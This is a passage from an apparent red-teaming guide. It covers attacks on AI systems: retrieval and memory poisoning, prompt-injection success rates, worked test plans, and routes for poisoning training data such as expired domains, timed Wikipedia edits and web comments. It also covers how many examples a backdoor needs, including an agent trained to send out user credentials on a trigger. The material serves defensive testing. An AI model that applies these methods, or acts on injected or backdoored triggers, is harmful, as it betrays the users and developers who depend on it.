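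With five such texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, the chatbot gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but the share matters little because the model receives only the few texts that the retriever picks. The planted texts therefore compete only with the handful of documents about the same subject. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that works with a single planted text per question.

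Those success rates may overstate how well the attacks work on today's products. Many systems cut documents into short chunks before storing them, which can separate the two parts of a planted text. Many also use a reranker, a second model that compares each retrieved text more closely with the question and reorders the results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that earlier attacks lost much of their effect under these conditions, and that the results depended heavily on chunk size and reranker type. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also found large drops in attack success with a reranker, and argues that tests without one are incomplete.

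This protection may not last, however. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, an attack designed for chunks and rerankers did consistently better. Some attackers can also study the reranker itself, because many are public.

A red team should therefore test the real pipeline. The OWASP AI Exchange guide suggests putting a test message in a document, adding the document by a route an attacker would use, such as a wiki edit or a support ticket, and checking that the retriever returns it. The team then checks whether the model acts on the message. Pasting the message directly into the model's prompt would not test the retriever. The guide also recommends testing whether a false author or date makes the system trust a document more, and whether deleting the document also removes it from the search index and any caches.

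### Planted memories

An attack on an assistant's memory has one more step, because the assistant must first save the false memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The document contains text designed to make the assistant save a false claim about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attack succeeds only if the assistant retrieves that memory in a later conversation and acts on it.

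They tested six models, using one language model to write the attack text and another to criticise its failures. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about how to behave in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of these, but only 6.5% of the memories meant to change its actions, such as how it handles files. The rates were lower for all six models when a separate program, rather than the model, decided what to remember.

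The memory program retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when the later question was related to it, and at most 18% of the time when it was not. Pulipaka and colleagues also measured how often the full attack succeeded, from reading the document to the harmful behaviour. On related questions, it succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour and 3.0–66.0% of tests of actions, depending on the model. On unrelated questions, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. A tester who asks only unrelated questions, such as one about the weather after planting a false shopping preference, will therefore miss most of the attack's effects.

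The wording of the attack matters just as much. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of memories about conversational behaviour. A team that tried only this version could wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe. Wording also affects tests of defences. One improved system prompt cut Kimi-K2.6's save rate for these memories to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% after Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the attack to the new prompt.

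### How often prompt injection succeeds

Published success rates for prompt injection range from 0% to 100%, even for recent models. Most of the differences come from what the researchers counted as a success and how hard they tried to make the attack work.

Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, a competition with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. To count as successful, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user an answer that hid it. The average success rate was 4.8% against agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% against agents operating a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

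These rates could overstate or understate the risk. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the average includes many poor attempts. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 worked, but at least one worked in 13 of 37 scenarios, so persistent attackers could break about a third of the tasks.

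Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which the company planted one fixed message, written as if it came from the user, in the tool outputs of 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The message worked between 0% and 45.4% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Adding a short instruction to treat tool outputs as data reduced the highest rate to 4.6%, although another model still followed the message in 11.6% of cases. Reflection AI points out that the test shows resistance to this one message, not to attackers who adapt. One model also had a low rate partly because it completed few tasks at all, so testers should measure ordinary performance too.

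Resistance to attacks in one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step attacks in a web browser worked, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. But up to 100% of attacks worked against the same models on a coding benchmark, where the malicious text was in "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads for a task. This is probably because a skill is supposed to contain instructions, so the agent can't simply ignore them.

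Saban also found that the highest published success rates, 42–98%, came mostly from retired models and from the weakest model in each study. But more capable models may not resist attacks better. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which more capable models were more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.64. In the competition, the correlation was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

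A large number of successful attacks can also make testing look more thorough than it was. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then attacked it with new methods. The model trained on the larger collection did worse, with 19 of 40 tasks hijacked in its worst test compared with 11 for the other. The test was small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so a red team should count the different techniques that worked as well as the total number of successful attacks.

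### What red teams do, and whether they neglect poisoning

In 2023, Fabian and Crisp listed the six kinds of attack that Google's red team considered most relevant and realistic: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft. They expected most attacks on AI systems to be ordinary cyberattacks, and noted that standard access controls do a lot to prevent poisoning and backdoors.

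Microsoft's published work concentrates on finished products. By October 2024 its red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five of these operations: harmful instructions placed on an image, an automated telephone scam, a chatbot's replies to distressed users, gender bias in generated pictures and a flaw in outdated video software. None involved poisoned training data. For each test, the team records the attacker, the techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the resulting harm. Where it can, it labels the techniques with MITRE ATLAS codes, which let different teams compare their findings but don't determine what to test first.

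Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for trying simple attacks first, because real attackers do. They quote another study's saying that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". In their experience, basic techniques often worked as well as mathematical ones, or better, and the best attacks combined weaknesses in different parts of a system. By this reasoning, a red team should try poisoning last, because it is uncertain and an attacker who can hijack the current assistant has little reason to wait for its developer to train a new one.

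One weakness of the argument is that it relies on attacks people have noticed. People may notice an assistant sending a strange email but miss a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears, so the number of known incidents could understate how common poisoning is. The number could also be about right, since there would be few incidents if few people were trying. Poisoning by the public has certainly happened. One example, given by nccdavid, is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to produce offensive messages after users fed it enough of them.

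A red team that receives a finished product can attack it through its inputs but can't repeat its training. The OWASP AI Exchange guide lists poisoning among the key threats to test for in predictive systems, but not in its list for generative ones. The guide describes performance validation, in which developers check the model's answers on a set of test inputs, as a way to detect poisoning. This can reveal poisoning that causes more mistakes in general, but it would probably miss a backdoor like the one in the BadNets road-sign model.

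For a product built on a vendor's finished model, it makes sense for a red team to start with run-time attacks, such as prompt injection and adversarial inputs, and the team may not be able to test for poisoning at all. But a company that trains on data from customers, contractors or the public needs a poisoning test, because prompt-injection tests can't show whether one of those people could plant a backdoor.

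### Combining attacks

Testing each attack separately can miss the most serious problems. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the team first used prompt injections in less common languages to discover the names of a product's internal functions. Knowing those names, the team used another injection to get the product to write a script that called the functions. Running the script sent out private user data.

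Poisoning can also make a later run-time attack possible. Fabian and Crisp give the example of a language model that grades essays. A student gets access to the training data and inserts the word "Serendipity" into all the essays with the best grade. The model learns to associate the word with good grades, so the student only has to include it in future essays to exploit that association.

A similar attack on an AI agent could deliver the trigger in a web page. The attacker poisons the training data so that a certain phrase makes the agent run a harmful command, then puts the phrase on a page that the agent is likely to read. The page needs no suspicious instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection might not flag it. The attacker also doesn't have to send the victim a message or know when the agent will visit the page.

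More steps have to succeed for such an attack to work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the poison gets into the training data, a 50% chance that the backdoor survives later training and a 40% chance that the victim's agent reads the page. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. An attacker can raise the last probability by putting the trigger phrase on many pages, but can do little about the first two after training ends. A red team can skip the first two steps by training the backdoor into a copy of the model, then checking whether the trigger still works when it arrives through a web page. It should also show the page to a clean model to check that the page alone doesn't cause the behaviour.

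Prompt injection can also lead to poisoning. An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection might be able to make it write to a folder of training data, if the agent has permission. The attacker could then poison the next model without direct access to the data. This is one reason to include an agent's permissions in the first list.

### Case 1: a spam filter that retrains weekly on user reports

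An email provider retrains its filter every week on messages that users have marked as "spam" or "not spam". Anyone can open an account, so an attacker, unlike the one in the study by Nelson and colleagues, can send messages to their own accounts and choose the labels.

1. **Poisoning through user reports.** The team retrains an isolated copy of the filter with false reports from a few test accounts. It tries to get a chosen sender's legitimate mail blocked and to get a certain kind of phishing accepted. This comes first because the attacker has to wait only a week, the effect could reach every user, and altering one's own emails can't block someone else's.
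2. **Adversarial inputs.** The team rewords phishing messages and alters their images, starting with simple tricks. Attackers can do this today and check the results in their own accounts. But each success helps only with the attacker's own messages, and the next retraining may fix the problem once users report them.
3. **Prompt injection.** The team can skip this if the filter is a simple classifier. If a language model reads the mail, hidden instructions like those in Google's example become possible, and this test should move to the top because it is so cheap.

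A team with only one day should begin with the adversarial inputs, since even a small poisoning test requires retraining.

### Case 2: a support assistant on a vendor's closed model

A shop's customer-service assistant runs on a vendor's language model. It reads customers' messages and attachments, searches help pages and old support tickets, and can issue refunds. The shop doesn't train the model and can't inspect its weights.

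1. **Prompt injection that leads to a refund or a data leak.** The team puts instructions in messages, attachments and tickets, and checks what the assistant does. It also sends forbidden refund requests directly to the payment system, as the OWASP AI Exchange guide suggests for any tool. If only the assistant's prompt forbids a refund, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can get one. This comes first because every customer can try it, and can keep trying.
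2. **Planted documents.** The team submits a ticket containing a false refund policy and asks related questions from another account. The harm may be smaller than with a hijacked tool, but one ticket could mislead many customers. The same test should check whether the search returns documents that the customer has no right to see.
3. **Planted memories.** This matters only if the assistant remembers customers between conversations. If it does, the team should plant a memory in one conversation and ask a related question in another.
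4. **Adversarial inputs.** These matter if the assistant judges images on its own, such as photos of damaged goods.

Data poisoning is not on the list because the shop can't retrain the vendor's model or compare it with a clean one. The shop can ask the vendor where the training data comes from and whether that data includes the shop's conversations, and it can repeat its ordinary tests whenever the vendor updates the model. If the shop later fine-tunes a model on customer ratings, poisoning becomes a realistic threat and belongs near the top of the list.

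### Case 3: a coding agent with open weights and contractors' data

A software company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on coding examples written by contractors. The finished agent reads code repositories and web pages and can run commands on the company's computers.

1. **Prompt injection through code and web pages.** The team hides instructions in files, bug reports, web pages and skills. Any outsider who can edit one of these can attempt the attack, and a hijacked agent could run harmful commands immediately. The company should test the agent after fine-tuning, with its real tools and permissions, because the published rates for open-weight models vary so much and fine-tuning could change them.
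2. **Poisoning by a contractor.** The company has the weights, the data and the training program, so it can test this properly. In a team of 20 contractors who contribute equally, each one supplies 5% of the examples. That is about the share of ratings that Rando and Tramèr had to poison to get a backdoor into a chatbot, although the share could be quite different for coding examples. The training runs should start in the same week as the injection tests so that the results arrive in time.
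3. **A trained-in trigger in a web page or repository.** If the poisoning test produces a working backdoor, the team checks whether the trigger also works in text that the agent reads during a task. This shows whether a contractor could activate it after leaving the company.
4. **A backdoor in the downloaded model.** Someone may have tampered with the weights before the company got them. The team can check where they came from and look for suspicious behaviour, but it can't try every possible trigger.
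5. **Adversarial inputs.** These come last because the agent works mainly with text and code. An attacker who can change what it reads will usually find it easier to give it instructions than to make it misjudge a file.

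## Tracing how outside data reaches the training set

The software company with the coding agent knows who its contractors are, but another developer trained the company's model first, probably on web pages that include text from site owners, commenters and Wikipedia editors. To find out who could have poisoned the model, an assessor has to trace each kind of data back to the people who can write it.

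### Drawing the path

Tracing is easiest when the assessor starts at the training run and works backwards. The assessor lists every file the run reads, including the starting weights, and asks which person or program produced each one and from what. They repeat this for each input until they reach someone outside the organisation. An assessor who starts from a list of official sources may miss an old dataset that a script still adds to the training data.

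For the coding agent, one line on the diagram might lead from the training run to a merged file of examples, a script that removes duplicates, a shared upload folder and finally the 20 contractors. Another would lead from the starting weights to a public model repository, the model's developer and that developer's web crawl. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, distinguishes between attacks on models trained from scratch and attacks on fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is exposed to both, although it can usually inspect only its own part of the path.

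The assessor then marks who can add or change content at each point and when the content becomes final. The timing matters because an attacker only has to keep bad content in place until someone copies it.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the content becomes final | What the assessor should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, and anyone who can comment or post | When the crawler copies the page | Crawl dates, and whether the text includes comments |
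| Wikipedia snapshot | Any editor, until someone reverts the edit | When the snapshot program copies the article | Snapshot date, and any delay for corrections |
| Dataset of web links | Whoever owns each domain at the time of download | At each new download | Fingerprints of the original files |
| User feedback | Any account holder | When the developer exports it for training | Limits per account, and which account sent what |
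| Contractors | The contractor, or anyone with their login | When the developer accepts the work | The author of each example |
| Downloaded dataset | The publisher, its sources, and anyone who takes over its account | At download | Exact version and fingerprint |
| Downloaded model | The same people, plus everyone who could write to its training data | At download | Origin of the weights and what the developer discloses about the data |

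The diagram should also include people and AI agents inside the organisation. Any of them with write access to the upload folder could change an example after a reviewer has approved it. If the developer uses a language model to write or rephrase training text, the assessor should add that model too.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could somehow get bad examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways that someone with little money could do this to datasets collected from the web.

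Outside data can reach the training set through expired domains, and this route is the easier one to measure. Many large image datasets contain only links and captions, so users must download the images from the original websites. If a website's owner lets the domain name expire, someone else can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new images instead of the ones its builders saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

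"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $60 would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets it examined. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on domains that $1,000 could buy on the day of its release, because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

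The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, which are part of the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for captions that already suited the attack, replaced the matching images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time.

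An attack on an old dataset works only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack, such as domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one match in one dataset, but it was a reseller showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a sample of the domains with altered images.

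The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Developers usually train on the snapshots of the whole encyclopaedia that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, rather than on the live site. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays in the snapshot if the program making it copies the article before the correction. The program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular one and edit that article shortly beforehand.

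"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" used past edits and corrections, without making any new edits, to estimate that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. For the other languages studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The 6.5% is a conservative estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and an attacker could try again on the same article. Editing limits and bans would stop most attempts on the scale needed to corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia.

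### What changed after the disclosure

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool to check each image against its hash and discard any that don't match.

A hash check can reject harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would reject the other 1.8 million, though most had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. The check also can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash.

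Three datasets published after the first version of the study still had no hashes, so an assessor should check each dataset rather than assume its maintainers have fixed the problem. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the study reports no change to the snapshots.

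### The chance that a planted comment reaches training

Wikipedia makes up only a small part of a modern pretraining set, such as 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines another route into training sets, the comment sections on ordinary web pages.

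They estimated the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a final training set. An attacker's comment has to get onto the page, survive the conversion of the page to plain text and pass the developer's filters. The overall chance is the product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

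The vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(captured | injectable) is the chance that the extracted text contains the comment, given that the attacker could post it. The filter rate covers only comments that survived extraction, so multiplying the rates doesn't count any loss twice.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They found comments on 3.4% of them. They did not post anything on real websites. Instead they took saved copies of pages, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, and ran the pages through the tools used to make Dolma 3. Of these simulated comments, 71.9% were still there after text extraction. Three filters then cut the number further:

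| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The full sum is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, which gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

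To get n poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker has to try to poison about n divided by the inclusion probability pages. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to plant a backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.0013, this would require 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempted pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have comments, so an attacker who chose pages with comments would need far fewer attempts.

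Other parts of the estimate overstate the attacker's chances. The 3.4% includes pages that show comments but would not accept a new one. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of pages to attempt would rise to around 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would remove some comments before a crawler arrived, and a crawler might never return to the page. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

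The poison itself seemed to have little effect on the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but this barely helped. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, so a short comment hardly changes the score. That limits what an attacker gains from better writing, but it also lets a false claim pass if it appears below a good article.

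### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertisements proved not to be a workable route, although anyone can pay to place text on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read, and none of the text it did collect came from an advertiser.

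Some developers also use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. Rephrasing removed nearly all the strange-looking poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger phrases attached to them survived in only 6.7%. Fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

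Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors with odd triggers than against false claims in ordinary language. If a developer rewrote every page, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09% for the claims about companies, and to about 0.009% for documents that need their trigger phrase. An attacker would have to attempt about 2.8 million pages to get 250 of these trigger documents into the training set.

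### Running the same sum on another pipeline

Defenders can measure these rates more accurately than outsiders because they have the real pipeline. They take a sample of saved pages, insert harmless marker sentences where outsiders could write, and run the pages through an isolated copy of the pipeline. The markers that remain in the output show how much outside text survives.

It's best to measure each step separately. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, a test on 10,000 random pages would leave only about 13 markers, too few for a reliable estimate. A test on 2,000 pages that already have comments would leave about 80, and the defender can multiply that survival rate by the share of pages with comments to estimate the overall probability. The markers should vary in length and style, because a filter may treat a long technical comment differently from a single sentence.

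The same method works for sources other than the web. Suppose a chatbot's developer samples 5% of the conversations that users rate highly, and 60% of those pass its filters. Each highly rated conversation then has a 3% chance of entering the training set, more than 20 times the figure for web comments. An attacker who wanted 50 poisoned conversations in the training set would need to produce about 1,700 highly rated ones. If the developer considered at most five conversations per account, the attacker would also need more than 300 accounts.

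Because the rates multiply, a tenfold cut at any one step cuts the total tenfold. For web comments, the developer would probably lose the smallest amount of useful data by making this cut at text extraction. A program that removed 90% of the comments would lower the extraction rate from 71.9% to about 7.2% and raise the number of pages an attacker would have to attempt from 190,000 to 1.9 million. To get the same reduction from the quality filter, the developer would have to discard 90% of the pages that now pass, nearly all of them harmless.

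Removing comments also discards useful text, because the discussion is often the most useful part of a forum or programming site. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could instead filter comments separately from the main text, or look more closely at comments that appeared between two crawls. For a dataset of links, checking each file's hash at download takes little effort but may reject many good files. Developers who use contractors can easily record who wrote each example, which lets them remove one person's work if that person turns out to be malicious.

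### Attempts in the world

In any reported case, an assessor can check whether the false claim came from the chatbot's training data or from a live search. A link to a recent false page suggests the system found it through a live search. So does a false answer that appears within hours of the page's publication, because developers rarely train and release a new model that quickly. The assessor can also ask the same question with web search turned off to see whether the false claim still appears.

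DuckDuckGo's false summary about Donald Trump's death fits this pattern. The Reddit group's posts dated the death to 7 June 2026, and the claim was in the search results by 25 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the answer cited a false news article next to an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said its search assistant had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo relies on finished models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The evidence therefore shows an effect on live search only.

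Similar stories also involve search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, which is too fast for ordinary retraining, despite the post's title. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit group for "biohackers" to influence chatbots' answers. Such posts could enter a later training set, but these cases don't show that any have.

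Poison Fountain is a campaign that offers website owners links to faulty code. There is no public evidence that it has affected training data or search results. Landymore reports that its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and that an anonymous member claimed the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Participating site owners control their own pages, so the attack depends on whether crawlers follow the links and whether the code passes the developers' filters. Nobody has published how often either happens.

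Users of Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, influenced what it learned. They also got it to repeat offensive phrases on command, which required no learning, so not every offensive message it posted was evidence of poisoning.

The best evidence that outside groups have influenced the training data of large language models concerns state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a family of public pretraining datasets, for articles from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets. They found 118 million, including duplicates from different crawls. The outlets range from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled ones such as Russia's RT.

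In English, state media made up 0.19% of pages in the 2025 data. The share was much higher in some languages with little other text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. Government-controlled outlets published 58.5% of those Uyghur pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the dataset. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after 2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Such blocking can make a training set more one-sided even if no one adds new propaganda.

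Finding an article in a dataset doesn't show that it changed a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in *State media control influences large language models*, and found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because those countries differ in many other ways, the researchers also studied China in more detail. According to Li and colleagues' summary, they found state-coordinated articles in multilingual training sets, and models they trained further on such text became more favourable to the Chinese government. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models were better at completing phrases from state media than the models in the original study, which suggests that this material is still reaching training sets.

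This is evidence of an effect through training data, but not of a hidden backdoor. Governments also publish these articles for human readers, so finding one in a training set doesn't prove that anyone wrote it to influence a model. A developer may still want to limit the articles' effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian data by topic as well as by website. They argue that blocking state-controlled sites is not enough because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so independent Russian websites may also repeat the official position.

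## Estimating how much poison is needed and whether its effect lasts

The web-comment calculation in the previous section used a target of 250 poisoned documents. That number comes from an experiment with a very simple backdoor, and attackers may need far more documents, or fewer, for other backdoors. A red team also has to consider whether the backdoor will still work after the developer trains the model further.

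### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure an attacker's strength mainly by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. By that measure, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data has to write a billion tokens to poison a model trained on a trillion, so poisoning should get harder as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poison needed does grow with the training set in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

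The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations in all. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

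Each poisoned document started with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a gibberish payload of several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison rates by tokens were:

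- **All models:** 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens.
- **Smallest model:** 600 million × 20 = 12 billion training tokens, and 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%.
- **Largest model:** 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens, and 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%.

The attack worked at least as well on the largest model, even though the poison was about 22 times more diluted in its training data. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models also made little difference.

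Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that the backdoor trigger had little effect in the 7B and 13B models until they had been trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which perplexity rose steeply. The 600M model needed roughly 150 to 250. The number is therefore only "near-constant", as in the paper's title, and 250 is just the lowest that worked of the three amounts tested.

### Why more clean data may not help

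A rough calculation shows how the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. In each training step, the program averages the pulls of all the examples in a batch and moves the weights by that average times a step size, the learning rate. Clean text without the trigger does little to counteract the poison, as noted earlier, so the weights that respond to the trigger move by a total of about

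shift ≈ η · n · g / b

where η is the learning rate, n the number of poisoned examples, g the pull of one example and b the batch size. The size of the training set doesn't appear. The weight-shift formula given earlier does depend on the poison rate, because it assumes that training continues until the clean and poisoned pulls balance. That may never happen for weights that the clean data barely affects.

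This simple formula also predicts that a lower learning rate requires more poison. Souly and colleagues found this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate rose 4.5-fold, from 20 to 90. The formula predicts a sixteenfold increase, so it leaves out something important.

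The amount of poison needed may also depend on how it is spread across training batches. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with a similar German backdoor. At poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, the attack was about equally successful after the same number of poisoned examples. But when they put more poison in each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. In a test with batches containing only poisoned examples, the backdoor worked well after four batches of 1,024, or about 4,100 examples. They suspect that the model must be trained on poison in a certain number of separate steps.

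It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. The simulated web comments in the study by Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment were more than 30 times as long. If the number of tokens matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match that experiment's 420,000 tokens. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try posting on about 6.5 million pages, instead of the 190,000 needed for 250 comments. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make it longer, but nobody has shown that one very long page works as well as 250 separate documents.

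### How many examples fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so an attacker can easily control a larger share of them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. A formula they fitted to the results was

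attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for an 80% success rate gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the data equally well, so it shouldn't be used outside this range. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 examples for the German backdoor to pass 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

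For each poisoned example in the Llama experiment, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger and trained the model to refuse it. As the dataset grew, they added only harmless examples, so the poison always made up half of the harmful requests. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but it didn't test whether adding thousands of extra refusals would help.

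A backdoor that makes an agent take an action may require many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to send away the user's credentials whenever the system date was in a certain year. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the dataset. Reaching that rate became common at about 1,000 examples. The amount of clean data again made little difference, though it varied only fourfold.

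Chance strongly affected the results near the threshold. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, even though the final training loss was almost the same. A red team that trains a single model with 800 poisoned examples could therefore get a very misleading result.

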